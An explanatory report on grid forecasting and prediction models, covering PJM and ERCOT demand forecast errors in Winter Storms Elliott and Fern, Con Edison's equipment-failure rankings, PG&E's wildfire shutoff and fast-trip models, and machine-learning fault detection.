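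Another cause was the front itself, which reached the major Texas cities several hours earlier than forecast and brought a sharper fall in temperature. Woodfin (2023), in *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, also told ERCOT's board that its models lacked demand data from similarly cold periods without forced disconnections. The only colder days in the previous 15 years came during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers. Recorded demand peaked at 69,812 megawatts in that storm, but ERCOT estimates that it would have reached 76,819 without the cutoffs. A model trained on the recorded figures would underestimate how much electricity people want in extreme cold.

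### Winter Storm Fern

By January 2026, PJM had a much better comparison for a severe cold spell: its winter record of about 144 gigawatts, set on January 22, 2025. As Winter Storm Fern approached, PJM forecast a new record of 147 gigawatts for the morning of Tuesday, January 27. It later defended that forecast as reasonable because demand had grown by about 2 gigawatts since the record, and the forecast effective temperature, which accounts for wind, was 2°F lower than on the record day, which would add about another 2 gigawatts.

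The actual peak on January 27 was 136.4 gigawatts, according to PJM's preliminary data. Effective temperatures were 6°F warmer than forecasters had expected on January 22, and many schools and offices had closed because of the snow. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools typically announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., hours before the morning peak. PJM also has no common source of data on closures and no reliable way to estimate their effect on demand in megawatts. PJM said remote work has made closures more common.

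The table compares PJM's evening forecasts for the next morning's peak with the demand for which buyers bid in the day-ahead market.

| Date | PJM forecast | Buyers' bids | Actual peak | Forecast error | Difference between bids and actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 27 | 147.2 GW | 137.2 GW | 136.4 GW | +7.9% | +0.6% |
| Jan. 28 | 144.4 GW | 133.2 GW | 136.6 GW | +5.7% | −2.5% |
| Jan. 29 | 141.4 GW | 135.9 GW | 139.0 GW | +1.7% | −2.2% |
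| Jan. 30 | 141.7 GW | 132.6 GW | 138.5 GW | +2.3% | −4.2% |

The bids were closer to actual demand on average, but were too low on three of the four days. They are also not pure forecasts, because buyers can bid for less than they expect to need and buy the rest in real time.

PJM's longer-range forecasts were worse. On January 27 it expected to break its winter record on each of the next three days, with a peak of 148 gigawatts on January 30, according to PA Environment Daily (2026), but demand did not break the record on any of those days.

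Other operators also forecast too much demand. Before the storm, PJM, MISO and ERCOT made forecasts that were 5% to 12% above actual demand at the hours when they expected it to peak, according to FactSet, a financial data company. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) attributes its error to closures and to extra cloud that kept parts of Texas slightly warmer than expected. ERCOT's errors had already changed direction by January 2024. Before a cold spell that month, it forecast a peak of 85.5 gigawatts, but demand fell well short of that, according to *Concerns over Winter Storm Heather in ERCOT Nullified* (Bennitt, 2025), an article from a company that sells forecasts.

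### Separating weather errors from model errors

A demand forecast can fail because the weather forecast was wrong or because the model misjudged how customers would respond to the weather. An operator can separate the two afterward by running the same model again with the weather that actually occurred:

forecast error = [model(forecast weather) − model(actual weather)] + [model(actual weather) − actual demand]

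The first bracket is the error from the weather forecast, and the second is the error from the demand model. ERCOT calls the second run a backcast and publishes the average model error for each month. A monthly average can hide the error during a single storm.

PJM's January 27 forecast was 11 gigawatts too high. Based on PJM's explanation, if 2°F is worth about 2 gigawatts, an error of 6°F accounts for about 6 of them, and closures and other errors in the model would account for the other 5. This split is rough because demand changes by only approximately the same amount for every degree. Demand was 2.6 gigawatts higher on January 29 than on January 27, although the effective temperature was about 1°F warmer, which also suggests that closures had lowered demand. More schools and offices may have reopened by January 29.

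The wrong temperature forecast was an input error rather than a distribution shift in the demand model, which might have performed well given the right temperature. Closures did produce a small concept shift, much as the 2020 lockdowns had, and timely data on closures could help as mobility data did then.

PJM attributed its error during Elliott mainly to unfamiliar cold and the holiday, which suggests that most of it came from the model and the adjustments by staff. ERCOT had both kinds of error, and its review does not divide the total between them. More accurate weather forecasts would have helped PJM a great deal during Fern but probably much less during Elliott, when its models would still have had to extrapolate.

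### Average error and worst misses

PJM's average forecast error for January 2026 barely reflects the large errors during the storm. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives an average error of 1.73% over all hours and 1.87% at the daily peak, both well within the usual 3% target. Yet the error at the daily peak was 7.65% on January 27 and 5.41% on January 28. These figures are slightly lower than those in the table above, probably because the data or the hour compared differs. One day's error of 7.65% adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to a 31-day average.

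Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for the Texas utility commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, called average error a "wholly inappropriate" measure. She told S&P Global that the misses and their size matter, not the mean, and that the industry has no standard for forecast accuracy but should have one.

The argument is strong for reliability. Operators hold reserves that can absorb ordinary errors, so reducing forecast error from 2% to 1.5% on a mild day does little to prevent blackouts. Under-forecasting demand by 8% on the coldest day of the year may exhaust those reserves when power plants are also most likely to fail. A model's average error can fall even as its forecasts get worse in storms, just as a model that predicts equipment failures can have high overall accuracy and still miss failures.

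The worst miss also has weaknesses as a measure. The worst miss from a single winter is weak evidence that a model has improved, because a mild winter may not test it seriously. The largest error also tends to grow with the length of the record, so a five-year maximum is not comparable with a one-year maximum. An operator judged only on its worst under-forecast could improve its score by always forecasting too much demand. Average error remains useful for judging the everyday cost of scheduling too many or too few generators.

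A better report would give the average error and the largest errors in each direction, in megawatts as well as percentages, and describe the weather on the days those largest errors occurred. Smith and Kimmel already do part of this by listing every day with a peak error above 3%, separating the high forecasts from the low ones, and giving a reason for each. January 2026 had four such days, and the forecast was too low on only one of them.

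The measured error also depends on the period chosen. Enverus, which sells a competing forecast, calculated that PJM's day-ahead forecast had an average error of 3.89% from January 26 to 30, more than twice PJM's monthly figure. Enverus reported an error of 1.83% for its own model over the same five days. This suggests a more accurate forecast was possible, but a vendor can choose which week to publish, and one good week is weak evidence that a model will do better in the next storm.

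### The costs of forecasting too low and too high

An average of absolute errors counts a forecast that is 5% too low the same as one that is 5% too high, but the low forecast is usually more dangerous for a grid operator. Slow-starting power plants may not be ready in time, and in the worst case the operator must disconnect customers, whereas a high forecast leads the operator to pay for plants it did not need.

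A standard result in decision theory shows how far an operator should lean toward the high side. Suppose each megawatt of under-forecast costs c₁ and each megawatt of over-forecast costs c₂. The cheapest level to plan for is the one that demand exceeds with probability

c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

If a shortage costs 19 times as much per megawatt as a surplus, the operator should plan for a level that demand will exceed only 5% of the time. In practice, the cost per megawatt of a shortage isn't constant. Reserves cover the first few thousand megawatts at modest expense, and the cost jumps when they run out.

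The operator can add this margin openly and leave the forecast unbiased. ERCOT did this with wind power during Elliott. It normally uses a forecast that actual output has a 50% chance of exceeding, but before the coldest hours it switched to a lower one that output had an 80% chance of exceeding. It also prepared for more demand than its models predicted, and Woodfin credits this with keeping the low demand forecasts from affecting reliability. If the margin had been built into the demand forecast, it would have been harder to tell afterward whether the model was wrong or the staff had been cautious.

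In PJM, power plant failures did more harm during Elliott than the low demand forecasts. PJM began December 23 believing it had about 158,000 megawatts of usable capacity. Even with a correct forecast, it would have expected a surplus of about 22,000 megawatts. By the next morning, about 47,000 megawatts were unavailable, and PJM had little or no notice of most of the failures. It avoided disconnecting customers, but had to cut exports, run plants beyond their normal limits and ask customers to use less electricity.

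Expecting a surplus did leave PJM with fewer options. It saw no need to call plants that take a long time to start, and by the evening of December 23 it was too late to start about 3,000 megawatts of them. Another 1,692 megawatts were out for maintenance, and PJM could recall them only with 72 hours' notice. PJM might have made the same decisions with a demand forecast of 136,000 megawatts, since the surplus would still have looked comfortable.

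The harm during Fern was mostly financial. PJM paid generators $805 million in "uplift" over ten days, according to *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor. Uplift compensates generators that follow PJM's instructions when market prices do not cover their costs. About 99% of it went to plants that burn mainly natural gas.

The timing of gas purchases increased PJM's exposure to forecast errors. To secure gas from Saturday morning, January 24, to Tuesday morning, January 27, PJM had to commit plants by 9 a.m. on Friday. That period included the hour for which it expected 147 gigawatts of demand, so it had to rely on a forecast made four days ahead. PJM also asked the operators of about 5 gigawatts of oil-fired turbines to save fuel for the coming peaks, which turned out lower than expected.

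Forecast error does not account for all of the $805 million. Romero Luna attributes the early commitments to uncertainty over gas supply and over whether some plants could start in extreme cold, so PJM would have had reason to schedule extra plants even with a perfect demand forecast. Howland (2026), in *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’*, reported in October that the utility Monongahela Power is seeking to recover $145 million in a complaint to FERC over these costs, contending that the early scheduling may have broken PJM's rules. PJM has asked FERC to dismiss the complaint.

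### What operators changed between the storms

After Elliott, ERCOT set out to buy a new backup forecast and more weather models, build demand models for extreme cold, and improve its tests of software upgrades. New England's operator added more cities to its weather forecasts. PJM hired an independent party to look for improvements in its forecasting, but its larger changes were to commit gas plants earlier before severe cold and collect more information on their fuel supply.

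The changes to plant operations appear to have helped. Romero Luna found that fuel-related outages in PJM peaked at about 1,600 megawatts during Fern, compared with 9,500 during Elliott, and credited PJM's more cautious scheduling. Gas producers had also prepared better, and production in the Northeast fell by about 5% during Fern, compared with 30% during Elliott. Equipment-related outages fell from 28,000 to 18,000 megawatts but remained much larger than fuel-related outages.

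In September 2026, FERC and NERC published their joint *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*. FERC announced that the grid had performed strongly and that neither the gas nor the electricity system had suffered significant disruption. It credited recommendations from earlier storm reviews and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. Howland (2026) reported in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* that power transfers between regions were also important. Still, grid operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts during Winter Storm Fern, and NERC's president, Jim Robb, told Congress in March that it had been "a near-miss event," according to Power Magazine. During Winter Storm Elliott in 2022, operators in the Southeast disconnected 5,400 megawatts of demand.

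There is much less evidence that demand forecasts improved. PJM's worst peak error in Elliott was 7.2%, and its error on January 27, 2026, was about 8%, although the later forecast was too high, which is the safer direction. Two storms are too few to measure a trend, and a fair comparison would require running the old and new models on each storm's actual weather. ERCOT's report on Fern explains why its forecast was high but gives no error figures, so it cannot show whether the new cold-weather models worked. In February 2026, PJM was still looking for a way to include closures in its forecasts.

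## Predicting equipment failures in New York and fires in California

A prediction that a cable will fail or a power line will start a fire is harder to check than a demand forecast, partly because a utility that acts on the prediction may prevent the failure or fire. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, began ranking its equipment by risk of failure in the 2000s. California's utilities now use related models to decide when to cut off power to keep their lines from starting fires.

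### Con Edison's records

Con Edison suspected in the late 1990s that its old records could help it predict failures, and in 2004 it began testing the idea with Columbia University. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes the results for two main kinds of equipment.

The first was the feeder, a high-voltage cable that carries power from a substation to a neighborhood's transformers. New York has just over 1,000 feeders, each with about 150 sections joined end to end. Con Edison designs its underground system to survive the loss of two feeders in the same network, which is stricter than the N-1 rule. But each loss adds load to the remaining feeders, and after enough losses the company has to shut down the whole network.

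The other was the manhole. About 50,000 manholes and service boxes give access to the low-voltage cables under the streets. At least 5% of the cables in Manhattan date from before 1930. When a cable's insulation breaks down, a manhole may smoke, catch fire or explode.

The feeder records were in fairly good order. The researchers reduced them to about 300 features, including the age and type of each feeder's components, its past outages, the load it was expected to carry and recent electrical disturbances. The manhole records were much worse. Most of the information about past events came from trouble tickets, which dispatchers wrote in shorthand, with at least 38 versions of "service box". Each ticket had a code for the type of trouble, but the codes did not match experts' judgments of how serious the events were, so the researchers relied on the free text instead.

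They also had to work out which cables ran into which manholes. The cable records came from the accounting department, and the first attempt to match them to manhole locations worked for only about half. Correcting misspelled identifiers and choosing the nearest plausible manhole raised this to about three quarters. About 5% of the matched cables were then too long to be real, which helped the researchers find more mistakes.

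Mistakes like these can ruin a ranking, because a feeder wrongly linked to a few extra failures goes to the top. Rudin and colleagues concluded that cleaning the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. They also found cases where confusion over time zones and entry dates made an outage's consequences appear to come before it. Their models then made perfect predictions "for the wrong reasons." An ordinary test on held-out records would not expose this fault, because those records contain the same wrong times.

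### Why the model produced a ranking

In *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution*, Rudin saw no reasonable alternative to prediction for targeting maintenance on a low-voltage network this large. Con Edison could inspect or replace only a small part of its equipment each year, so it needed to know where to start. The model gives each component a score, a weighted sum of its features, and ranks the components by score. Training sets the weights so that components that failed score higher than those that did not.

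The simplest measure of a bad ranking is the number of misranked pairs, in which a component that survived scores at least as high as one that failed. This measure treats a mistake near the bottom of the list the same as one near the top, although crews will only ever reach the top. The manhole model therefore minimized a different quantity:

Σₖ ( Σᵢ e^−(scoreᵢ − scoreₖ) )ᵖ

Here i indexes the components that failed and k those that did not. The inner sum is large when component k scores higher than many components that failed. Raising each inner sum to a high power p makes the largest sums dominate the total, so training concentrates on moving healthy manholes down from the top of the list.

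The researchers first tried to predict manhole events about 60 days ahead, as Con Edison's experts had suggested. This proved nearly impossible because insulation decays over months or years, so they extended the period to one year. Feeder risk changes much faster, as repairs, new equipment and summer heat alter the pattern of failures (a form of concept shift). From July 2008, the feeder system therefore built a new model every four hours.

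The researchers had to estimate the average time between failures, because a ranking alone does not show whether even its first item is worth repairing. In one example, their software calculated that replacing 34 of the riskiest cable sections on a Brooklyn feeder, for about $650,000, would lengthen this time from 140 to 192 days, reducing failures from roughly 2.6 to 1.9 a year. A manager can compare that reduction with the cost of a failure. The ranking also leaves out the cost of the work. *Machine Learning with Operational Costs* (2011) points out that a crew following the ranking strictly might cross the city and back for each manhole.

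### The blind tests

Rudin and colleagues trained the manhole model on one year's events, using only features from before that year, and then shifted both periods forward to predict a later year. In the blind test, their database did not contain the later events. For the Bronx, they had data through 2007 and part of 2008, and ranked 27,212 manholes by their risk for 2009. Eighteen of these manholes had a serious event that year.

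| Part of the ranking | Manholes | Manholes with a serious event | Expected from a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2,721 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Next 10% | 2,721 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Remaining 80% | 21,770 | 8 | 14.4 |

The top tenth of the list thus had a recall of 44%. A random ranking would place eight or more of the 18 there only about once in 6,000 tries, so the model's ranking was clearly better than chance. How much better is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 22% to 69%. The second tenth of the list did no better than chance. Precision was low, as the base rate would suggest. Con Edison would have had to inspect about 340 manholes in the top tenth for each one that had a serious event.

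Feeders fail far more often, which allows a firmer test. By 2008, more than 60% of failures occurred on the 15% of feeders that the model ranked most at risk, compared with less than 30% in 2005. Fewer than 1% occurred on the 25% ranked least at risk. The bottom of the list may have been as useful as the top, because it showed engineers which feeders they could leave alone. These results use the ranking from just before each failure, so they provide little evidence of how well the model could have predicted failures a year ahead.

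Con Edison put the feeder ranking into a tool at its main control centers. After one feeder failed, operators could see which others were most likely to fail next, alongside an older calculation of which failures would do the most damage. The two lists can differ, so an operator may reasonably give priority to a feeder near the top of both.

The share of summer network-days without a feeder failure rose from one in five in 2002 to about one in three in 2009, and Rudin and colleagues put the odds against a chance result at more than a billion to one. These figures do not isolate the model's contribution, because Con Edison had been doing preventive work since 2002 and the version of the model that updated every four hours had been running for only a year.

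*Reactive point processes* (2015) describes a later model for the same manholes, which allowed the risk to rise after an event and then fade. The paper reports that the model was competitive with a standard survival model based on counts of past events when ranking about 53,000 manholes for every day of 2010. At the time, Con Edison gave each manhole a targeted inspection every five years, in addition to ad hoc inspections. If the extra risk fades, an inspection soon after an event is more useful than one at the next scheduled date.

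### Predicting fires in California

In California, utilities worry more about starting fires than about outages. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, has two ways to act on a prediction of fire risk. In a public safety power shutoff (PSPS), it disconnects lines before dangerous weather arrives. PG&E's *PSPS Pre-Season Report* (2026) describes this as a last resort. On less extreme days, PG&E leaves the lines on but makes their protection more sensitive, so that a line trips within a tenth of a second of a suspected fault. It calls these fast-trip settings Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings.

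Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025) sets out the chain of models behind the shutoffs on local lines:

ignition probability = probability of an outage in this weather × probability that the outage starts a fire

catastrophic fire score = ignition probability × Fire Potential Index

The Fire Potential Index rates how likely a fire is to become catastrophic under the day's conditions. Splitting the problem this way makes sense because PG&E has records of many outages, far fewer ignitions and only a few catastrophic fires. But errors multiply, so if each of the three factors is 30% too high, the final score is about 2.2 times too high.

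PG&E tests the models by back-casting, or running them on past weather to see when they would have recommended a shutoff. In August 2025 it adopted a new version of its weather model and had to recalibrate the others. It lowered two of the minimum conditions for considering a shutoff, from 0.22 to 0.20 on the fire index and from 7 to 6 on the catastrophic fire score, so that certain past catastrophic fires would still have met them. It then compared the old and new guidance on the 15 largest events between 2008 and 2024. Five of these events appear below.

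| Start of simulated shutoff | Customers, old guidance | Customers, new guidance | Hours, old guidance | Hours, new guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 3, 2013 | 74,465 | 92,729 | 42 | 41 |
| Oct. 13, 2018 | 135,017 | 141,401 | 54 | 37 |
| Nov. 7, 2018 | 93,520 | 108,279 | 34 | 35 |
| Oct. 26, 2019 | 294,359 | 293,443 | 35 | 34 |
| Sept. 7, 2020 | 190,530 | 198,533 | 44 | 56 |

Over all 15 events, the number of customers who lost power and the total time without power each rose by 3%, which PG&E judged not material. Individual events changed much more. Time without power would have risen by 33% in September 2020 and fallen by 28% in October 2018. In a wider simulation covering 2017 to 2024, the number of shutoffs rose from 15 to 17.

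The back-cast is a good way to estimate how many people a new threshold would leave without power, but it is much weaker evidence that the models will predict the next fire. PG&E adjusted the thresholds until the known fires qualified, so their inclusion does not test the models' predictions. As a sensible precaution, PG&E kept the old weather model and guidance running as a reference for the rest of 2025.

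The next dangerous day may also differ from earlier ones. Past shutoffs in PG&E's territory involved dry offshore winds. On July 15, 2026, PG&E cut off power during onshore winds, which PG&E (2026) said do not typically create conditions that warrant a shutoff. This change in weather is a clear case of covariate shift, and a back-test made up of offshore-wind events provides little evidence of how the models perform in onshore winds.

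Some causes of fire are missing from the inputs. In 2022, 12 fuses of a type that PG&E uses in fire-prone areas failed and caused 10 ignitions, and in 2023 another 19 failed and caused 16. PG&E eventually found that crews had been keeping spare fuses in truck boxes without their original packaging. Moisture got in and swelled the boric acid that was supposed to put out the electrical arc. A model that predicted failures from a fuse's type, age and location could not have identified which fuses had been stored this way. PG&E threw away the badly stored stock and replaced fuses at about 1,400 high-risk poles, and it recorded no such ignitions in 2024 or the first seven months of 2025.

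### Outages and ignitions under fast-trip settings

PG&E can now use the fast-trip settings on 44,000 miles of local lines serving about 1.8 million customers. Filsinger Energy Partners compared the first seven months of each year since 2022.

| January to July | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages on lines with the settings on | 964 | 731 | 1,108 | 1,186 |
| Customers affected, counted once per outage | 852,179 | 689,082 | 925,215 | 925,505 |
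| Average time without power | 181 min | 204 min | 156 min | 141 min |
| Reportable ignitions | 17 | 7 | 22 | 10 |
| Ignitions per 10,000 miles of line per day | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Outages with no known cause | 44.5% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 32.5% |

The number of ignitions varies a lot from year to year, and many of those in 2024 occurred during record heat in July. The low figure for 2025 is encouraging but would be weak evidence on its own.

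PG&E's main claim is that the settings reduced ignitions by 65% in 2024. PG&E (2025) defines this as a comparison with the 2018 to 2020 average, under conditions that make a destructive fire more likely. PG&E had reported a reduction of 80% for the 2021 pilot, but that figure compared all ignitions on a smaller set of lines with the previous three years. The two figures therefore do not show that the settings became less effective.

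Neither figure separates the effect of the settings from that of PG&E's other work in those years, such as trimming trees and replacing equipment. The settings probably account for a good part of the 65%, because a line that trips sooner delivers less energy to whatever has touched it, but their exact share is unknown.

The harm to reliability is easier to see. The average time a PG&E customer spends without power each year rose by 188% between 2015 and 2024, which puts the company in the worst quarter of US utilities. Filsinger Energy Partners links this to the shutoffs, the fast-trip settings and a shift of spending from reliability to fire prevention. PG&E has been dividing lines into shorter segments so that each trip affects fewer people. For all of 2025, it reported an average fast-trip outage of 137 minutes and said it had adjusted the settings to reduce false tripping.

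Nobody knows how many of the trips are false alarms. Crews found no cause for a third of the trips in 2025. PG&E thinks many came from branches or birds that struck a line and left no trace, in which case those trips were not false alarms. Others may have happened without a fault.

PG&E also carried out four full shutoffs in 2025. Its *PSPS Pre-Season Report* (2025) records three in January, and its *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2025) covers the fourth, from June 19 to 22.

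### Who reviews the models

The California Public Utilities Commission, one of three bodies that oversee this work, requires a report after each shutoff on how PG&E made the decision, whom the shutoff affected and what damage crews found. Since November 2021, it has also required a monthly account of every fast-trip outage, and PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) shows that the requirement was still in force in July.

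Filsinger Energy Partners is the independent safety monitor that the commission called for after PG&E's bankruptcy. It works under a contract with PG&E and in consultation with the commission, and its role does not include recommending fixes or ranking risks. It looks for perverse incentives. For example, fast-trip outages hurt PG&E's reliability figures, so crews might be tempted to restore power without the patrol that should come first. The monitor examined about 20 of the quickest restorations and found that they appeared to follow the rules.

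The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety) evaluates each utility's wildfire plan. Energy Safety (2024) approved PG&E's update for 2025 but listed 15 areas for improvement. It then sent back the plan for 2026 to 2028, citing 12 critical issues. One was that PG&E had not properly represented how it prioritized projects. PG&E had 30 days to respond, and Energy Safety (2026) approved the revised plan on February 5. The plan includes machine-learning models that assess the health of equipment so that PG&E can repair or replace it before it fails.

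Two days earlier, the agency had approved San Diego Gas and Electric's plan, although Energy Safety (2026) found that the utility needed to improve its risk models. Such an approval covers a whole program of work, from tree trimming to inspections, and does not certify the models.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Decision theory offers a simple rule for acting on a warning. Acting costs an amount C whether or not a failure was coming. Doing nothing costs, on average, p × L, where p is the probability of the failure and L is the loss that acting would avoid. Acting is cheaper when

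p > C / L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shutoff costs 50,000 customers $200 each, or $10 million in total, and that the fire it might prevent would cost $10 billion. The expected savings then justify a shutoff if the chance of that fire is at least 1 in 1,000, even though 999 of every 1,000 shutoffs at that threshold would be false alarms.

Under the same rule, even a good ranking may not justify inspections. Suppose it costs $1,000 to inspect and repair a manhole, and a serious event costs $200,000. The threshold is then 0.5%, but only about 0.3% of the manholes in the top tenth of the Bronx list had a serious event. Inspecting the whole top tenth would cost more than it saved, though inspecting the first few hundred might still be worthwhile. If an event cost $500,000, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and inspecting the whole top tenth would be worthwhile. If inspections prevent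 only half of the events they target, L halves and the threshold doubles.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If a model is calibrated, a fire would follow on about 1 in 1,000 of the days to which it assigns a risk of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave their ranking unchanged but could turn hundreds of correct decisions into wrong ones. In the shutoff example, a model might predict a risk of 1 in 500 on a day when the true risk is 1 in 2,000. The utility would then impose a $10 million shutoff to avoid an expected loss of $5 million.

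Calibration is very hard to check at such low probabilities. By the rule of three, a utility would need about 3,000 comparable days with the power on and no fire to show that the risk was below 1 in 1,000. PG&E set its threshold of 6 by looking at past fires, and the number is not a probability. Any such threshold implies a trade-off between outages and fires, but a utility can set one without stating that trade-off.

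False alarms also take crews away from other work. PG&E used to have about 100 open repair orders at any time for an old type of liquid-filled fuse. When it began inspecting poles with drones, it found many more fuses with low liquid and issued about 6,800 new orders in 2023 and 2024, each with a 90-day deadline. PG&E acknowledged that this may have delayed more urgent repairs. These fuses had caused three ignitions, compared with 50 from other types over the same period. In August 2024 PG&E extended the deadline to a year and arranged to clear vegetation first around roughly 2,200 of the poles, which accounted for 79% of the estimated wildfire consequences. Repair orders had increased because PG&E changed its inspection method, but in a model trained on the number of orders, the increase would have looked like a sudden wave of deterioration.

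The formula also adds up costs that fall on different people. Customers bear most of the cost of a shutoff, through spoiled food, closed businesses and medical equipment without power. California utilities are strictly liable for property damage from fires their equipment causes, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways from the California Public Utilities Commission SB 254 Wildfire Report*, so they may have to pay even if they were not negligent. In the invented example, a utility that bears only $1 million of the shutoff's cost but all of the fire's would shut off power at a risk of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the best threshold for society as a whole. If someone else covered 90% of the fire damage, the utility's threshold would return to 1 in 1,000, but only because it would then happen to bear the same share of both costs.

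To reduce the burden on the people whose power is cut most often, PG&E installed 1,446 home batteries in 2024 and planned another 1,500 for 2025. The state applies a version of the same cost rule to whole projects for burying power lines. Energy Central, a trade site, reports that eligible projects must have benefits at least equal to their costs. The ratio of benefits to costs does not show whether the people who pay are the ones who benefit.

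### Outcomes that preventive action hides

A utility that replaces a cable cannot find out whether the old one would have failed that year. For each warning, its records contain only the outcome of the choice it made, whether or not it acted. If the utility acts on every serious warning, it learns what happens without action only in the cases it considered safe, so it can count the failures it missed but not its false alarms.

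Retraining on such records can make a model worse. If a model flags 1,000 old joints, of which 100 would have failed, and crews replace all 1,000, the records will show 1,000 high-risk joints and no failures. A new model trained on them may then rate old joints as safe. Con Edison had this problem with transformers, which it replaced at any sign of trouble. Its manhole records had the opposite problem. After a serious event, crews often installed more neutral cables, which normally carry no current. A large share of neutral cables therefore reflected a past event rather than predicting a future one, and the researchers had to leave this feature out.

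PG&E's IONA model predicts transformer failures from smart-meter readings, weather and past outages. PG&E recently retrained it on its own successful interventions from 2023 and 2024, along with earlier failures. This keeps transformers that were replaced before they failed from counting as healthy. But it treats an engineer's judgment that a transformer was about to fail as an actual failure, and engineers looked at those transformers because IONA had flagged them. If engineers tend to agree with IONA's flags, retraining will make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

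Physical evidence can partly show whether a fire would have started if the power had stayed on. After a shutoff in August 2021 that affected about 50,000 customers, crews patrolled 3,200 miles of line, and PG&E's *PSPS Update* (2021) reported at least four cases of damage or hazards that could have started a fire. But a damaged line would not always have started a fire, and a branch that could have started one by touching a live wire may blow away before crews arrive. PG&E uses similar evidence to evaluate a system that trips lines when it detects a fallen wire. Of 360 such trips in 2024, the company judged that 55 had probably prevented an ignition, though the other 305 were not necessarily false alarms.

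A control group gives much better evidence. Con Edison had a program that deliberately overstressed feeders so that weak points would fail during the test rather than in the middle of summer. The researchers compared the tested feeders with others that Con Edison had scored as equally at risk but left alone. The direct-current test did no better than doing nothing. Con Edison later switched to alternating-current and modified tests, and feeders tested that way did better than the control group.

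Con Edison could make this comparison because losing one feeder does not normally cut off anyone's power. PG&E could not reasonably leave lines on in a dry windstorm to test whether they would start a fire, so the best available evidence on shutoffs is likely to remain indirect.

### Looking for faults before they happen

Waveform monitoring is meant to detect equipment failures while they are happening, which should leave less doubt about whether a warning was right. Sensors record the detailed shape of the voltage and current, and software searches for small distortions. *Application of Advanced Electrical Waveform Monitoring and Analytics for Reduction of Wildfire* (Wischkaemper and Benner, 2025) gives the example of a branch lying across two conductors. It can cause a powerful arc, but the fault may be temporary if the branch touches the wires only now and then. If software recognizes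 the first contact, a crew may be able to remove the branch before it causes a worse fault.

EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, says in *Substation PQ and RFI* that often only highly trained staff can find the relevant events in the recordings by eye. It therefore sees a use for neural networks. Joo's *Low-Current Arcing Detection and Location for Wildfire Mitigation* similarly proposes using high-resolution recorders at substations to detect the arcing that comes before a failure.

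Southern California Edison has built the Advanced Waveform Anomaly Recognition system (AWARE), which compares voltage and current readings from substation recorders with values predicted from the physics of the network. It uses machine learning to match any anomaly to a catalog of known faults, such as a loose connector or a failing capacitor, and then estimates where the problem is. Engineers monitor the results through a dashboard and email alerts and pass them on to field crews, so the system does not disconnect anything itself.

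The utility's main result is that AWARE located problems to within their immediate vicinity 80% of the time in the pilot when it also had smart-meter data, according to T&D World's *SCE Accelerates Fault Detection with the Power of AI*. Southern California Edison's *New Technology Improves Grid Reliability* puts the figure at more than 80% and adds that the tool is in use at several locations.

The 80% figure measures neither recall nor precision. Suppose AWARE raised 100 alarms, 50 of them real, and missed another 50 developing faults. Its precision and recall would both be 50%, but it could still score 80% by correctly locating 40 of the 50 real faults it caught. T&D World reports that the system reduces false positives, but neither account gives the number of false alarms, missed faults, or cases behind the 80%. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of US investor-owned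 utilities, gave AWARE its highest award in June 2025. The award shows that the industry is interested, but it does not replace a blind test like the one in the Bronx.

PG&E credited its own sensors and smart-meter models with preventing nine potential ignitions in 2025, six of them through the smart-meter models. It identified these cases from inspections after each alarm, in which crews found hazards such as a tree touching a live wire or a broken pole hanging from its own cables. Each find is persuasive because the crew could see the danger, but the finds do not show how many hazards the sensors missed. PG&E expects to need several fire seasons before it can measure any effect on the number of ignitions.

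## Detecting faults on power lines

Unlike the waveform sensors in California, a protective relay has to act without an engineer's input. When lightning, a fallen tree or failed insulation causes a short circuit, the relay has to detect the fault and open a circuit breaker before the current damages equipment or destabilizes the grid. It generally has less than a quarter of a second to do so, according to a 2022 Sandia National Laboratories note by Reno and Blakely, *AI-Based Protective Relays for Electric Grid Resiliency*. *Controlled Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) tests models that use only 10 to 50 milliseconds of measurements.

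### Dependability and security

A relay can fail to trip during a fault, or it can trip when the equipment it protects has no fault. Engineers call avoiding missed trips dependability and avoiding unneeded trips security. After a missed trip, the fault continues until backup relays farther away disconnect it, usually along with healthy equipment. An unneeded trip shifts the line's power onto neighboring lines, which can overload them if the grid is already under strain.

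Setting a relay to catch more faults usually makes it more likely to trip when there is no fault. Suppose a line normally carries up to 1,000 amperes and a short circuit draws 5,000. A relay set to trip at 2,000 amperes would disconnect the line during the short circuit but not during normal operation. A lower setting would catch weaker faults, but the relay might then trip on the brief surge when someone switches on a large transformer nearby. Acting faster also increases the risk of error, because the relay has measured less of the waveform.

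Existing relays set a high standard for machine learning to meet. In PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a committee of relay engineers at the IEEE, an engineering association, warned that a method with a 99.9% success rate would still cause dozens of failures a day if utilities used it throughout a major grid.

### How inverters change fault currents

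A conventional generator can push several times its normal current into a short circuit. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that limit their current to protect their components. If inverters replaced most of the generators in the example above, the same short circuit might draw only 1,300 amperes. The relay set at 2,000 would not detect it, and lowering the setting to 1,200 would leave little room above the normal load.

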